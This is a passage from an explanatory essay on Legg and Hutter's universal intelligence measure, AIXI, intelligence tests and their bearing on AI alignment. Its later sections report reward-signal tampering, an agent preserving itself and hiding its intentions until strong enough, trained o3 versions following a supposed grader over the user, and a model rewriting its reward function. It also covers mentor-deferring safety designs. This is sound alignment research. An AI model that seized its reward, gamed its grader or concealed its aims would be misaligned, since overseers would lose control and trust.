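Later results support the warning about complexity. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods that train neural networks to choose actions. The methods' scores differed greatly after short training, but with enough training their highest scores were comparable to classical Q-learning's. Neural networks can handle far richer environments than classical Q-learning, so a test on which they score similarly probably contains too few environments that require this ability. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to Q-learning with neural networks.

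The test solves only half of Hutter's problem of bounded resources. It limits the computing time of the environments, but an agent can raise its score by computing for longer, without penalty.

### Hernández-Orallo's tests

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published a test based on Kt in 1998, before Hutter defined AIXI. In their C-test, the test-taker continues letter sequences that short programs generate, and the Kt of a sequence determines its difficulty. The test includes a sequence only if all short programs that fit it agree on the next letter. It excludes a, b, b, c, c, for example, because "the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then every letter twice" continues with d. People's results on the C-test correlated with their IQ scores. But the test measures only prediction, not how well an agent explores. Finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program also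 required running over two trillion programs.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive test that suits agents of any ability and speed and that an examiner can stop at any time. In early trials of such tests, people did no better than simple Q-learning. The environments had only three, six or nine states with random connections, and good and bad rewards followed a fixed random path through them. Legg and Veness suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. The result could also mean that a measure without a human bias does not rank people much above simple programs, as Legg and Hutter had thought possible.

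In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo, in *Artificiality's First Exam*, returned to sequences with a very different reference machine, a language model. A program is now a hint in ordinary English. For the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", a suitable hint is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of the continuation is the smallest value, over all hints p that lead the model to it, of

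−log₂ P(p | visible terms) + log₂ τ

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text of the hint, and τ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it processes. A hint with probability 2^(−30) that requires 1,024 tokens gives a difficulty of 40 bits. If the model finds the continuation without a hint, only the second term remains. A larger language model searches for good hints, so the results are upper bounds on the true difficulty.

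This method can produce questions too hard for the models being tested, because the examiner starts from the rule and the model has to discover it. Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine and obtained 51 usable sequences from 151 candidates. He tested twelve language models on them and found a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it solves half of the questions.

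A comparison of three small models used as the reference machine shows that the choice still matters. The abilities below, in bits, are approximate midpoints of the published ranges.

| Reference machine | Usable questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 239 | 121 | 125 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 160 | 87 | 77 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 152 | 78 | 98 |

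Claude Haiku is ahead of Gemini Flash-Lite on one machine and behind on the other two. The question sets are small and not identical, so chance may explain some of these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of both on every machine.

Hernández-Orallo accepts that the new test favours English and Western culture, because he wants difficulty to reflect human knowledge. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) instead try to keep human knowledge out of their test, which uses mostly binary sequences. Hernández-Orallo objects that they do not exclude sequences with several equally good continuations.

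### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued against measuring intelligence by performance, on the grounds that designers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practice equally, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He wanted tests of general AI to compare machines with people and to assume similar basic knowledge in both.

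Legg and Hutter agreed with part of this. They wrote that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and their measure rewards fast learning because it counts reward from the first step. But the score does not depend on where a policy came from, so a table of stored actions can raise it. Chollet's definition would count the table as prior knowledge, but its scope is narrower. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

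In Chollet's test, ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that connects the grids in each pair, then apply it to a new grid. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC became an industry benchmark, and in its third version, ARC-AGI-3, AI agents play video games. Hernández-Orallo points out that the tests don't use Chollet's formal definition. People designed most of the tasks by hand and calibrated their difficulty on human performance. However, the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects one kind of efficiency, because it compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need.

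AI models have now largely solved these tests. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that test in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored below 1%. By November, according to the same results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard software in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. These scores show skill at tasks meant to be new to the models, but efficiency in Chollet's sense also depends on how much training the models needed to acquire that skill.

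### How the definition is used today

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure to describe a continuum of intelligence. They place artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve in ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is at the top of the scale. They call their use of the measure "not literal" and calculate no scores.

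They also explain how to compare a language model with AIXI. Because AIXI learns from scratch, it should be compared with the model's architecture and training method together. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. This controls for experience, much as Chollet demanded. The specialised system may still do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set of tasks grows. If "all computable tasks" seems too broad, one could give more weight to tasks that interest people, but excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

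Developers and evaluators routinely compare AI systems on finite collections of tasks rather than with a universal measure. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula, calls it practically uncomputable and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks and estimates their difficulty from models' results. Such an index cannot rate the difficulty of a question that no model has yet solved, but Hernández-Orallo's method can. His ability scores correlate at 0.76 with the index across the ten models that appear in both. This is a first answer to Hutter's question about agreement with standard tests, but it covers only sequence prediction. No comparable result exists for a test in which frontier models must act in randomly generated environments.

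## Which of these problems matter for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is not evidence of alignment, because the measure counts only how much reward an agent collects. The theory of universal AI can help with alignment only if real systems are similar enough to AIXI, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

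### Is AIXI a model of real systems?

AIXI Labs believes that agents that plan far ahead and never stop learning come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. If so, theorems about when AIXI's variants are safe are also relevant to real systems. The organisation concedes that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. The gaps it identifies are its four questions on self-modelling, computational limits, normalisation and rival predictors. It is also unsure how closely real systems will approach AIXI, and by what path.

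Wyeth provisionally takes a "modest stance" that requires less. He regards AIXI as the simplest model rich enough to contain the alignment problem. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which leaves out the disasters that alignment researchers worry about. AIXI Labs would prefer to study efficient algorithms with guarantees in worlds where some mistakes are permanent, but nobody has such algorithms. Wyeth also thinks AIXI has a realistic level of detail. It plans with a predictor whose inner workings nobody can reliably read, and pretrained language models are also predictors of this kind. He admits that reinforcement learning trains behaviour directly, without a separate planner to inspect.

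Researchers in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think AIXI mainly shows what is missing from a theory of real agents. Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant think such a theory must first explain how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, and about its own successors. According to its *Research* page, MIRI now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

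The AI safety researcher Alex Turner agreed in 2022 that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he considered this irrelevant to alignment in practice. His reason was that AIXI searches for plans with high reward, whereas in training a neural network, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognising and moving rubbish, but the robot may never come to value the reward itself.

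### Taking control of the reward signal

Seizing control of the reward is the alignment failure that universal AI describes most precisely. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent that learns its goal from a signal can never separate the signal from what it represents. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

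Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a paper marked 1 in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, which refutes the first hypothesis. No observation could refute the second, since every reward comes through the camera.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 per step, loses one step's reward while preparing the test, and can show the camera a 1 forever if the second hypothesis is true. With a discount factor of 0.99, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%. With a factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 17%. With a factor of 0.5, no probability is high enough, because the lost step carries half of the total weight.

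The full argument, which ends in catastrophe for people, makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. Its prior does not strongly favour the intended goal over the hypothesis about the signal.
4. A test between the two is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as taking over the signal, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
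6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

The agent remains dangerous after the camera sees a 1, because it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. It therefore competes with people for the energy they need to survive. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the prospect alone of tampering later gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough.

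The assumption about the prior fails in some cases. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a memory cell in a computer on Earth. Michael Cohen accepts this example, but he expects agents that do useful work in the economy to model the physical world anyway. The hypothesis about the memory cell then needs few extra bits.

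Cohen also replies to Turner that an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out from its rewards what counts as success, so it must pursue reward deliberately, whatever its deeper motive. One critic answered that a monk can understand that a drug would feel intensely rewarding and still refuse it because it would change his goals. Cohen's example shows that a capable agent must understand its reward, but the agent might pursue reward in games without wanting to take control of the reward signal.

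There is some experimental evidence on whether models follow their grader, the system that scores their answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents about its grader. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy then uses the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

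The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while differences between the other authorities stayed small. In tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. When the user asked a late version for a random odd number, it answered 4 because stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

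These results are evidence against the view that trained models ignore reward, but following a grader's supposed preferences is different from seizing control of the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else. Turner points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. However, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes a middle position. A model might seek reward in the current episode, reinforcement for each individual action, or deployment, whereas AIXI represents only the pursuit of reward.

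In the discussion of AIXI Labs' announcement, a commenter objected to the whole set-up. In practice, designers use reward to communicate what they want, but AIXI solves a problem in which reward need not communicate anything, so the commenter found it unsurprising that AIXI ignores what the designers meant. The commenter would rather study assistance games, in which an agent serves a person whose goals it has to infer. People know that their own observations pass through eyes and nerves, yet they still learn what others want. The objection limits the argument to agents that maximise observed reward over long periods. Developers currently rely on pretraining and on reinforcement learning in limited episodes, but they have commercial reasons to build agents that work and learn for longer.

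### Agents that avoid the unprecedented

Two formal proposals keep a reward-maximising agent but make it avoid novelty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers its most probable world-models, adding them in order until their total weight exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. For example, suppose that it has four world-models and two plans:

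| World-model | Weight | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average chooses the novel plan, which scores 0.81. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers A, B and C. The novel plan's worst case is then 0, so the agent chooses the familiar one. With β = 0.8, it considers only A and B and chooses the novel plan.

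A pessimist explores too little, so this agent, like Mentee, sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn more reward. It has the same long-run guarantees as Mentee. Cohen and Hutter also proved a safety theorem, in which designers first choose a complexity class of events and a suitable set of world-models. For any event in the class, a high enough β then makes it as likely as they wish that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does. The designers do not have to describe the event, so the theorem could cover ways of seizing the reward signal that nobody has thought of, provided that the mentor never uses them.

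*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar guarantees from a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. Experience teaches the agent to expect good rewards, but in an unprecedented situation the universal prior still gives some weight to programs that predict −L from then on. If q is the probability of that outcome, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over when this value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

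Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can recognise an event E in the history. The safety theorem requires

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant. The optimising part of the agent then never triggers E before a mentor does. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L that designers need.

In the long run, the agent also matches or beats its best mentor, to within a small margin, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. But the bound on its losses grows with the square of L. If K(E) + C is only 20 bits, L must be about a million, and the bound guarantees nothing until after about 10^38 steps. The agent may do far better than the bound, but strengthening the safety guarantee weakens the performance guarantee. The mentors also have to stay involved for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the theorem's schedule, planned exploration puts them in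 control of about 19% of steps around step 1 million and 3% around step 1 billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. The agent is incomputable. It also avoids good novelty along with bad, so it can never achieve a simple-to-describe result that its mentors cannot. The mentors must act safely even in situations that other policies have created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop it.

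### What each open problem would answer

**The prior.** A better theory of priors would help predict what a system does in situations unlike its training. Wyeth argues that AIXI could persist in a deranged belief about the source of its reward if its prior gave too much weight to a bad hypothesis. This would look much like goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The malign-prior argument describes an extreme case. The prior also affects the mitigations, because K(E) and C depend on the reference machine. Without a justified choice of machine, designers cannot tell which events a given L covers. The prior is therefore the most important of these problems for alignment, although attempts to find a natural machine have made little progress.

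One open problem is how long an agent's planning horizon can be before seizing its reward becomes worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem. Cohen has also proposed sealing an agent and its operator in a room for each episode and designing the agent to maximize only that episode's reward. He doubts that most developers would accept such limits without regulation, because long-term planning is useful. For alignment, how much useful work a short-sighted agent can do therefore matters more than which discount function is most natural.

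**Optimality and exploration.** AIXI Labs considers the central question to be how an agent can learn to act competently for people without corrupting the process by which they teach it. Asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal here, because an agent that achieves it has to try everything, including fatal plans. The two pessimistic agents are instead designed to do as well as a mentor. They have provided the most direct results on alignment in universal AI, but the results don't show how an agent could safely go far beyond its mentors.

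Solving the **embedding** problem would show whether a guarantee still holds when an agent can alter itself or build another agent. MIRI's researchers rank this problem first. Wyeth considers it less urgent because AI has so far improved itself by speeding up software engineering, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise in the expected form. He also thinks that an aligned superintelligence could work out safe self-improvement on its own. But AIXI Labs' own approach faces an embedding problem too, because a restricted agent could build a successor without the restrictions.

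A related difficulty is the grain of truth problem, which arises when an agent's prior does not include the true environment, as can happen if that environment contains equally powerful agents. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem that their agent matches its mentors assumes that the prior includes the true environment, but their safety theorem does not. The problem therefore threatens the agent's performance more than its safety.

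**Utility beyond reward.** Wyeth thinks that alignment may require a precise answer to whether designers could give an agent a goal that it cannot satisfy by seizing a signal. His work with Hutter lets AIXI maximise a utility function over histories, but a history contains only actions and percepts, so the agent may still prefer percepts that are pleasant but false. He has suggested making utility depend on the true environment as well. Cohen considers an agent that knows it will never see another reward. It cannot test whether reward depends on the box or the camera, so it has reason to try to do well under both hypotheses.

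A critic of the AIXI approach points out that it assumes designers can give an agent any goal they choose. Developers cannot do this with neural networks, and a network may learn a different goal from the one they reward. Wyeth replies that a bad prior can produce similar behaviour in AIXI, but he is unsure whether bad priors account for everything that can go wrong in training.

**Computable versions.** The value of all these results depends on whether they carry over to machines that can be built. AIXI Labs plans to test whether agents built on language models show the risks that the theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking, and whether its mitigations work on them. Wyeth expects the theorems to hold for real systems only approximately, with errors large enough to prevent an exact transfer of human values, so he aims for agents that do little damage while people correct them.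 No theorem yet shows that a trained network behaves like any of the safe variants of AIXI.

### Could this research make AI more capable?

The same understanding might help people build more powerful agents. A commenter asked AIXI Labs how it would handle such discoveries, given that AIXI is designed only to maximize its reward. A team member replied that the group would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it. Another reply conceded that the worry has some basis. People who had thought about AIXI or the foundations of agency arguably played key roles at leading AI companies, and a start-up called Q Labs wants to build AIXI. But engineers usually produce new capabilities before theorists can explain them, and any alignment research that achieves something may carry this risk.

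AIXI Labs intends to publish openly, mainly because it expects powerful AI to arrive too soon for the group's work to speed up its development. This reasoning is plausible for proofs about incomputable agents, but less convincing for the group's work on why neural networks generalise, because a method that gave developers better control over generalisation would probably also make their systems more capable.
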